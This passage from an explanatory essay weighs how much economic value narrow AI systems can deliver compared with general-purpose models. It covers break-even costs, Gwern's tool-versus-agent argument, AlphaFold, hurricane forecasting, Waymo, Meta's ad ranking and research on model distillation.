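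The 87% is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti got their figures for how many tasks machines did in each period from ChatGPT's research tool. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as in ChatGPT's figures, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

History therefore suggests that the economy needs broad coverage and that narrow machines can provide much of it, but slowly. The tasks that remain are the ones that narrow machines have failed to take over in seven decades, and a general-purpose model would help with only some of them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. A chatbot can't do physical work, and many parents would want a human teacher even if a robot could do the job. Giving up general-purpose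 models would sacrifice little value in tasks like these, because they would remain bottlenecks either way.

### Rare tasks and shared training costs

Barnett's trillion-dollar example showed how sharing one foundation model could lower the cost of automating many tasks. The saving matters most for rare tasks, where a model of one's own might never pay for itself. If a model costs F to set up, saves v on each case and costs c per case to run, it breaks even after

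N = F / (v − c)

cases. Suppose each case that AI handles saves $20 of a worker's time. A specialized model costs $150,000 to build and test, then $0.10 a case to run, so it breaks even after about 7,500 cases. A general model already exists, and a new task requires only $1,500 of instructions and testing. It costs $1 a case, which includes a contribution to its developer's training costs, and it breaks even after about 80 cases. The specialized model is the cheaper of the two only above 165,000 cases, where its lower running cost makes up for the cost of building it.

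How much this matters depends on how common the tasks are. Imagine an economy with five million cases, divided equally among very common, fairly common and increasingly rare tasks:

| Number of tasks | Cases per task | Net saving with specialized models | Net saving with a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $19.8 million | $19.0 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | $18.4 million | $19.0 million |
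| 100 | 10,000 | $4.9 million | $18.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | None | $17.5 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | None | $4.0 million |

If firms can choose, they use a specialized model for the most common task and the general model for everything else. They save $79 million, about 75% of it through the general model. Without the general model, they would still save $43 million, because they would use specialized models for the fairly common tasks. Losing the general model would therefore reduce the saving by 46%, which is a large loss but much smaller than the general model's share of the market. The loss would be smaller if common tasks made up more of the work.

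Cheaper specialized models would also shrink the loss. If AI could build one for $15,000, as Drexler's on-demand services might, the break-even point would fall to about 750 cases and the loss to about 21%. At $1,500, a specialized model would be the better choice for every task in the table. But today the cheapest way to make a specialized model is usually to fine-tune a general-purpose one. Without general models, developers would need another cheap method, and an AI that could build a good specialized model for any task on request would itself be fairly general.

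Rare tasks also provide little training data. A model trained on only 100 past cases may be inexpensive but perform badly, whereas a general model can apply what it learned from other tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data from one task can improve performance on others. The last stretch of automation in that model is still always slow, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as everything before it.

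Of the arguments for generality, this one best supports a shared general model, because the saving comes from using the same training for many tasks. The model doesn't need to be autonomous, and it doesn't need to be a frontier model if a weaker one handles the rare tasks well enough. Aguirre's proposal would keep part of this saving because it allows some general-purpose AI, while a ban on all general-purpose models would lose much more of it.

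### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that customers will abandon AI that only gives advice. The idea of such "tool AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2011 used Google Maps as an example. It ranks and displays routes, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent AI could work the same way and be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. Aguirre uses "tool AI" more broadly, to include driverless cars.

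Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time a decision needs, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, and a competitor without the supervisor will win. The law is the same as the earlier formula with σ = 0.5, with the person's share of the time in place of 1 − s.

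People working with an AI can also make the result worse. In chess tournaments where humans and computers played as teams, the humans at first added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided who won. A supervisor who mostly approves the machine's choices also loses the skill to spot a bad one. Customers, too, usually want the work done for them, just as a traveller would rather be driven than get excellent directions.

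*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how the time needed to check AI output can favour giving AI a whole sequence of steps. Its example is a data scientist whose job includes fetching data, analysing it and drafting a report. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to check any piece of AI output, and the AI gets the first and last steps right 95% of the time. It gets the analysis right only 60% of the time, and the person could do that step in 8 minutes. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the analysis, and the whole report takes about 29 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the finished report, sending it back until it is right, the average is about 18 minutes. This assumes that the check catches every error, and it ignores the AI's own time.

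The evidence fits this account. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with records of how people use Claude, and compared similar steps in different workflows. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. It did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. They took the order of steps partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model, and both sources gave similar results.

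Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which programs to use. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size, and Gwern expects AI that makes such choices to get more from its training. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by giving advice and stopping there. Critics reply that choosing one's own training examples is very different from acting freely in the world. Trading programs, for instance, are among the most autonomous AI in use, but their owners tightly restrict what they can do.

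Many jobs also aren't urgent. Suppose a human check costs an insurer $5 and its AI wrongly approves one claim in a hundred. Checking a $10,000 claim saves $100 on average, which justifies the cost, but checking a $50 claim saves only 50 cents. As the AI's error rate falls, fewer claims are worth checking. There is therefore pressure towards autonomy, but it is stronger for some decisions than others. Rules that required human approval only for large or irreversible decisions might sacrifice little value.

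*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agent-like because users want that. But this is an argument for autonomy, which narrow systems such as trading programs can also have. Several narrow systems could also form one of Demirer and colleagues' chains if they covered every step and passed their output along reliably. Generality matters when the steps vary from case to case, because each step that no narrow system covers breaks the chain and requires a person to intervene.

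### The facts in dispute

Drexler, the advocates of specialized models, Aguirre and those who see generality as the main source of value disagree partly about how much risk to accept. They also disagree about several questions of fact:

- **How much work is common enough for a model of its own?** Belcak and colleagues think agents mostly repeat a few routine tasks. The case for a general model is stronger if much of the value lies in rare ones. Measured use of AI by task can help here, though it leaves out work that AI can't yet do.
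- **How badly do the remaining tasks hold back the rest?** If people can move into them easily, tools could deliver much of what Aguirre hopes for. If they can't, most of the value may come only when AI covers nearly everything.
- **How cheaply can developers make new specialized models without a general one?** Drexler's picture needs a cheap supply of new services. Nearly all the successful specialized models so far began as general-purpose ones.
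- **Can separate systems work together as well as one system works alone?** Drexler expected large advantages from dividing the work, but teams of agents have so far gained little from it.
- **How much more is AI worth when it acts without approval?** Aguirre expects society to lose surprisingly little by keeping people in control, whereas Gwern expects anyone who does so to lose to competitors.
- **How much of AI's value will come from research?** A large share would favour scientific tools such as AlphaFold, unless most of that research turns out to need general abilities too.

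## What AlphaFold, driverless cars and ad ranking have delivered

AlphaFold is the best-known success of narrow AI. Two of its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and Aguirre cites it as evidence that society could keep much of AI's benefit without general AI. But Google DeepMind gives AlphaFold 2 away, so little of its value to science becomes revenue. Ad ranking gets much less attention in this debate but probably earns more than any other kind of narrow AI.

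### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. In the 1980s, for example, researchers worked out the shape of an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself, then designed molecules to fit into the enzyme and block it. One of these became saquinavir, which American regulators approved in 1995.

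Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape is much harder. The most common method is to grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work backwards from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have a measured structure. The protein folding problem is to predict the shape from the sequence alone. A computer can't solve it by trying every shape, because even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

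Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein shapes in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes someone has measured but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a method puts close enough to the right place. CASP's assessors treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

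Until 2016 the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, reached nearly 90 in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

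### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction in five steps:

1. It searches databases for similar proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other.
2. It sets up a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which describes how the two are placed relative to each other.
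3. A network of 48 blocks passes information back and forth between the sequences and the table. It updates the pairs in groups of three, which helps to keep them consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A can't be far from C.
4. A second network turns the table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them into place.
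5. The system feeds the result back through both networks several times, and finally estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The developers trained AlphaFold on measured protein structures. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new copy from scratch on both measured and predicted structures. This form of distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same design, made AlphaFold considerably more accurate.

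AlphaFold 2 didn't need a general-purpose model at any stage. It uses a version of the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025), but it learned from proteins instead of general text. This makes it an important exception, because nearly all the specialized language models started from a general model.

AlphaFold needed an extraordinary collection of data. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, holds more than 250,000 structures that about 60,000 biologists have contributed over nearly 55 years, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* puts the cost of replacing the archive at more than $23 billion when it held about 230,000 structures, or about $100,000 per structure. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the prizewinning work depended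 critically on this archive. Few other fields have a comparable archive, so AlphaFold's low training cost is a poor guide to the cost of repeating its success elsewhere.

### What AlphaFold changed in biology

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and its first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021. A year later it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) estimate in *AI in Science* that 218,000 articles have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, and many graduate biology courses now teach it as a standard tool.

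AlphaFold's effect on research output is less clear. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins. The AlphaFold group submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the AlphaFold group's work as a whole showed no such increase. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, says Google DeepMind supported it but describes the assessment as independent.

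Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that these comparisons can't establish that AlphaFold caused the difference, because more productive researchers may have started using it sooner. Hill and Stein give some reason to suspect this. They counted all the structures that biologists deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024 and found that the rate barely changed after AlphaFold's release. Both results could be true if only a small part of the field built on AlphaFold, but much of the 45% to 49% difference could still reflect who chose to use it.

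Hill and Stein also have a better test of cause and effect. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database had a measured structure. AlphaFold's predictions added little for those proteins but a lot for the rest. If AlphaFold matters, research should have shifted towards the proteins without measured structures. Basic research on them did rise, by 16% to 25% relative to the proteins with measured structures, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. One team studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish used AlphaFold to identify a group of three sperm proteins that recognise the egg, and then confirmed this with experiments.

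Biologists have kept doing expensive experiments partly because AlphaFold's predictions can't fully replace them. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which around 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug developer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached. But the predictions make experiments easier, because researchers can start from them when interpreting X-ray data.

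### Drugs and revenue

The financial value of these predictions is hard to estimate. At $100,000 each, the 200 million predicted structures would be worth $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid to measure most of them. The largest financial return would probably come from new drugs, but Hill and Stein found no sign that early drug research had moved towards the proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and their data exclude most of what drug companies do in private. They suggest that scientists first have to find out what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease.

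Investors expect large returns anyway. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Google's parent company in 2021 to design drugs with AI, has raised $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). AlphaFold 3 extended the earlier system to predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Isomorphic's own successor to AlphaFold 3 also estimates how tightly a drug will bind to its target, and the company reports that it is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test.

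None of Isomorphic Labs' drugs had reached human trials when the company announced its latest funding on 17 November 2026. In that announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentions positive results only from preclinical work. According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), the company hopes to start its first trials by the end of 2026, after earlier aiming for the end of 2025.

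Other companies are further ahead, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full US approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

Trials are slow and most drugs fail them. According to figures from the American regulator cited in the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third. So only 6% or 7% get through all three phases, which can take more than six years. Better design might improve these odds, but it can't shorten the time needed to observe how a patient responds.

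### Hurricane forecasts

AI gives weather forecasters their answers much sooner. Conventional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn patterns from past weather records. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company's model can give an extra day of warning and that others could now use it freely. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

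The model has also done well in practice. The US National Hurricane Center began including it in its official forecasts in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to early September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% five days ahead. The official forecasters can see the model's output, so their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

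*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes the forecasts for Hurricane Isaias in October. Conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. One storm is weak evidence, but the season's averages also suggest that DeepMind's model was more accurate.

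An extra day of hurricane warning can be worth a great deal to a city evacuating a hospital or deciding whether to close its port. Very little of that benefit becomes revenue for Google, because public agencies give forecasts away. Like AlphaFold, the hurricane model therefore produces much more value than it earns in sales.

### Driverless cars and rare situations

Waymo, Google's sister company, sells driverless rides directly to passengers. Its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At an assumed $20 a ride, that would bring in about $520 million a year. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

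On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. It had offered these rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and its cars continued to run on city streets.

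Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 cars in June, followed by software changes. Construction sites are common, but cones, signs and workers are arranged differently at each one, and few also have a row of patrol cars across the lanes. Most people would understand why the police had blocked the road even if they had never seen it happen. A driving system without this general knowledge depends more on earlier examples of similar situations.

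Drexler's insurer could pass an unfamiliar claim to a person and wait for a decision, but a car on a freeway has to act within seconds. Waymo could still avoid the problem by giving up freeways, which limited the damage to its business. Narrow systems can often earn a lot by doing the common part of a job and leaving the rest, but a lorry company that needs freeways would get little from one that avoids them.

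### Ad ranking at Meta

Whenever someone opens Instagram, Meta chooses which ads to show. Suppose a furniture shop offers $20 for each sale and this user has a 0.5% chance of buying. Showing its ad is worth 10 cents on average. If a bookshop offers only $5 but the chance of a sale is 3%, its ad is worth 15 cents, so Meta should show that one instead. A ranking model estimates these chances, and similar models choose the posts and videos that keep people on the site. The models are narrow because they only predict what users will do with a given item.

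Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, or 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). This quarterly ad revenue was more than four times what consumers worldwide paid for generative AI tools in all of 2025. Counts of "AI spending" usually exclude it because they cover only generative AI.

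All of this revenue depends on ranking models, but most of it would probably exist with simpler ones, since Facebook sold plenty of ads before its models were good. The models' contribution is harder to measure. Meta sometimes tells investors how much a new version increases "conversions", which are purchases and other actions that advertisers want. According to VectorShift's summary of Meta's October 2025 investor call, one new ranking model raised conversions by more than 2% on Instagram, and another raised them by about 3% on ads for apps. Belcourt's notes on a 2026 call give a gain of 1.6% for a later model on Facebook and Instagram.

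If advertisers paid Meta in proportion to conversions, a 1.6% increase would be worth about $1 billion a quarter. Such gains also compound. Two 2% improvements a year for ten years would raise Meta's revenue by 49%, which would make them the source of about a third of today's revenue, or $21 billion a quarter. The rate of two a year is hypothetical, and Meta chooses which successes to announce, but even a fraction of this would make ranking far more lucrative than driverless taxis.

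The benefit to society may be much smaller than the revenue. If a better model leads someone to buy a sofa from one shop instead of another, the first shop's gain is partly the second shop's loss. Better recommendations can also keep people on Facebook for longer without making them any happier. By contrast, most of the benefit of AlphaFold and the hurricane model never becomes revenue for anyone.

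Narrow AI can also be large. According to Belcourt, Meta described the later ranking model as having a trillion parameters and the complexity of a large language model. Meta has to run it in under a second.

The profits from this narrow AI help pay for general AI. Meta spent $34.91 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and released its first frontier model. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that if frontier AI breakthroughs took longer than expected, the company would use the extra computing power to improve recommendations and ads, as PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports. He evidently thinks ranking can still benefit from much more investment.

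### Conditions for success

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI like AlphaFold can greatly advance science when a problem has a defined objective, a vast number of possible answers, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. The other cases suggest that similar conditions matter in business, namely a clear measure of success, plentiful data and results that are easy to check.

| System | Measure of success | Data | Checking |
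|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Distance of each amino acid from its measured position | Decades of public protein structures | Cheap, because biologists were already measuring new structures |
| Hurricane model | Distance between the predicted and actual path | Decades of weather records | Wait a few days |
| Ad ranking | Clicks and purchases | Actions of billions of users | Wait minutes or days |
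| Driverless car | Crashes and traffic violations | Hundreds of millions of miles | Easy in common situations, slow in rare ones |
| Drug design | Healthier patients | Few successful drugs for each disease | Years of trials |

Drug design as a whole meets these conditions poorly, but some of its steps, such as predicting how a molecule binds, meet them quite well. This is probably why AlphaFold transformed a step in biology within a year or two, while the drugs have yet to arrive.

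Much paid work has no clear measure of success. A manager who settles an argument between two employees may never find out whether another approach would have worked better. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored about 18,000 job tasks on how well they suit machine learning, using criteria similar to those above. They found that most occupations include some suitable tasks but that few, if any, consist entirely of them.

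A task can also be suitable for AI but too small to be worth automating. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that tasks computer vision could do, such as checking products for defects, account for about 1.6% of American wages outside farming. Firms would profit from automating only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all wages. In the paper's example, a small bakery pays five bakers $48,000 each, and they spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A vision system could save at most about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to build and maintain.

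Neither study gives a total for all narrow AI. As a very rough check, perhaps two of the 14 medical scientists' tasks that Erdil and Barnett listed, analysing tissue samples and standardising doses, come close to meeting all three conditions. A plausible range for the whole economy might be 5% to 20% of paid work, but this is a guess, and it would rise if developers found cheaper ways to collect data and check results.

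Unlimited productivity in just part of the economy would still be worth a lot, though much less than advocates of broad automation hope for. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and no movement of workers to other tasks, it would raise output by at most about 5% if it covered 5% of the economy, and by at most 25% if it covered 20%. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, those limits are about $1.6 trillion and $7.5 trillion a year.

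The share of existing work is an incomplete measure because some narrow systems do things that nobody was paid to do. A company couldn't hire enough people to choose an ad for each of billions of page views, and no laboratory would have measured the structures of 200 million proteins. The value of this new work is additional to any savings in wages, and it is hard to predict because job surveys don't include the tasks.

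### General models inside narrow products

Some of these products now contain general AI or depend on it. Waymo has reported using Gemini to train part of its driving software to interpret rare and complicated scenes, so some of this narrow product's knowledge comes from a general model. Isomorphic Labs combines its prediction models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems", though the company didn't identify the models behind those agents in its announcement.

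Narrow models also help general ones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* supplies forecasts to Gemini, Google Search and Google Maps. When someone asks Gemini whether to cancel a picnic, a general-purpose model answers, but the accuracy of the answer depends on a narrow one. A count of general AI's revenue would include that person's subscription, even though part of its value comes from the forecast.

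Without general-purpose models, AlphaFold 2 would work as before. The hurricane model and Meta's ranking models would probably lose little, since they learn mainly from their own data. Waymo could keep its record on ordinary streets but would lose one source of help with unusual scenes, which are now among its main obstacles to growth.

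## Moving a general model's skill into small specialized models

AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of measured protein structures, but few jobs have a comparable archive of examples. Where examples are scarce, a developer can use distillation, in which a general-purpose teacher model generates examples to train a smaller student model. This complicates the case for narrow AI, because the specialized student gets its skill from a general-purpose model.

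### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They noticed that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information. Given a photograph of a BMW, an image classifier may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times higher than the one it assigns to "carrot", a difference that a person's label of "BMW" leaves out.

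Suppose a large model sorts customers' messages and gives one message a score of 5 for "refund", 2 for "delivery" and −2 for "job application". The model turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score for answer i and T is a number called the temperature. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.1%. At a temperature of 4 they soften to 60.7%, 28.7% and 10.6%. The order is the same, but the less likely answers are now large enough to affect the student's training.

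The student works out its own probabilities for the same message, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = λ·T²·H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − λ)·H(correct answer, student at 1)

where H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ measures how badly the student's probabilities q match the target p. The first part rewards the student for matching the teacher, and the second for giving the correct answer. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and Hinton and his co-authors usually got the best results with a low weight on the correct answers. Softer probabilities produce a weaker training signal, and the factor T² makes up for that.

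In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. In another test, researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

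A language model chooses its answer one token at a time, so a student model can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Companies that sell access to a model often hide these probabilities and show only the text, but outsiders can still train a student to predict that text token by token.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained students on text alone, although it owned the teacher. The teacher, R1, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. The table gives the percentage of problems that three of these students solved, with R1 and a general-purpose model of the time for comparison.

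| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on contest mathematics. On the four-option multiple-choice science questions, it did only slightly better than guessing. A small model can probably store a method for solving equations but not much knowledge of chemistry.

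Training a small model on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, also worked better than reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the mathematics contest. A model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

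### What students fail to learn

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT looked more successful than they were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But fine-tuning did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters often missed their errors.

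The same researchers had much more success copying a single skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in a test of Wikipedia facts, and a model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. This is encouraging for specialized models, since a company that wants a model to sort tickets doesn't need to copy all of ChatGPT's skills.

Later students learned more than style. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the steps in a student's reasoning to their source. A step probably came from the teacher if the teacher was much more likely to take it than the student was before training. Students took such steps on new problems, and these steps were associated with correct answers. Style and skill may also be hard to separate. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that training on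 a strong model's reasoning mostly changed how often students used words like "wait" and "but". They describe this as a change in speaking style, but "wait" often comes just before a model checks its work.

Very small models have trouble learning from very capable ones. Li and colleagues trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 34.2% on five tests after learning from short solutions, but 27.0% after learning from long, elaborate ones. A 32-billion-parameter student did better with the long solutions, averaging 73.0% compared with 59.3% for the short ones. Mixing the two kinds helped the smaller models. With one long solution for every four short ones, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9%, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone.

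Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teacher models with five student models. Their 3-billion-parameter student scored 29.6% after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 34.2% after training on solutions from a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, although R1 was better at math. They found that the most effective solutions use words that are not the student's usual choices but still rank among its plausible options. To measure this, they divide the total rank of the words in a solution (1 for the student's first choice, 2 for its second) by their total surprise, which is higher for less probable words. A low ratio predicted good results for all five students. But choosing a teacher is still an open problem, according to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), because a student may be unable to build on a solution even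 when it is correct.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, put the problem into a formula. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting unseen text. They found that

L_S = L_T + g·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are constants that they fitted to the results. The last factor, g, depends on the teacher:

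g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T/(d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

L₀ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training, and the other letters are additional fitted constants. A better teacher lowers L_T, which helps the student, but it also raises g because it is harder to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. A larger student can benefit from a better teacher. The formula describes how well the student predicts general English text, so it may not hold exactly for a student that learns one job.

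A student model can nearly match its teacher on simple jobs. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested students with under a billion parameters on labelling and summarising text. On labelling, the best student scored 66.3 and a teacher with 8 billion parameters scored 67.8. On summaries, the best student scored 75.1 and its teacher 88.6. A company could therefore expect a tiny model to sort its mail nearly as well as a larger one, but probably not to write replies as well.

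### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

Developers might avoid general teachers if they could train each specialist from scratch on its own job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task to find out when this fails. Each example was a string of 64 ones and zeros, with four switches that each selected four positions, so all four together selected 16. The network had to determine whether the selected positions contained an odd or even number of ones.

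The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-position task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they added the four easier tasks to the training, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-position task, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably solved each group of four first and then combined the answers, which is much easier than handling all 16 positions at once.

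Some narrow skills may therefore be out of reach without broader training, but the broader training here covered only five closely related tasks. If real work is similar, a legal model might need to learn grammar, logic and how to read contracts, but perhaps not Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived". They point out that driverless cars don't need to learn from a large body of text, which was also true of AlphaFold 2.

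They also compared distillation with pruning, which removes parts of a trained network and then retrains what is left. For recognising even digits, pruning produced smaller networks than distillation at the same accuracy, and from fewer examples. For predicting Python code, they pruned a general one-billion-parameter language model and compared it with students that learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Pruning again needed much less data for a given size and quality. But the students started with random parameters, while the pruned model kept much of what it had already learned. Developers usually distil into a model that already has some training, as DeepSeek did, and we can't tell from this experiment whether pruning would beat that.

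Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model had no separate Python section that a developer could cut out and keep. In the artificial task, skills were often so entangled that a pruned network could partly recover a skill that pruning was meant to remove. Extra training that pushed the network to use fewer connections solved this problem there, but the researchers didn't check what else their pruned language models could still do.

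Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what general intelligence in these models consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to move the ones they need into a small model. If its performance comes mostly from one general method, it may be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one. The pruning results don't show which is true, because two skills could be distinct even if they share the same neurons.

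### Trying a small model first

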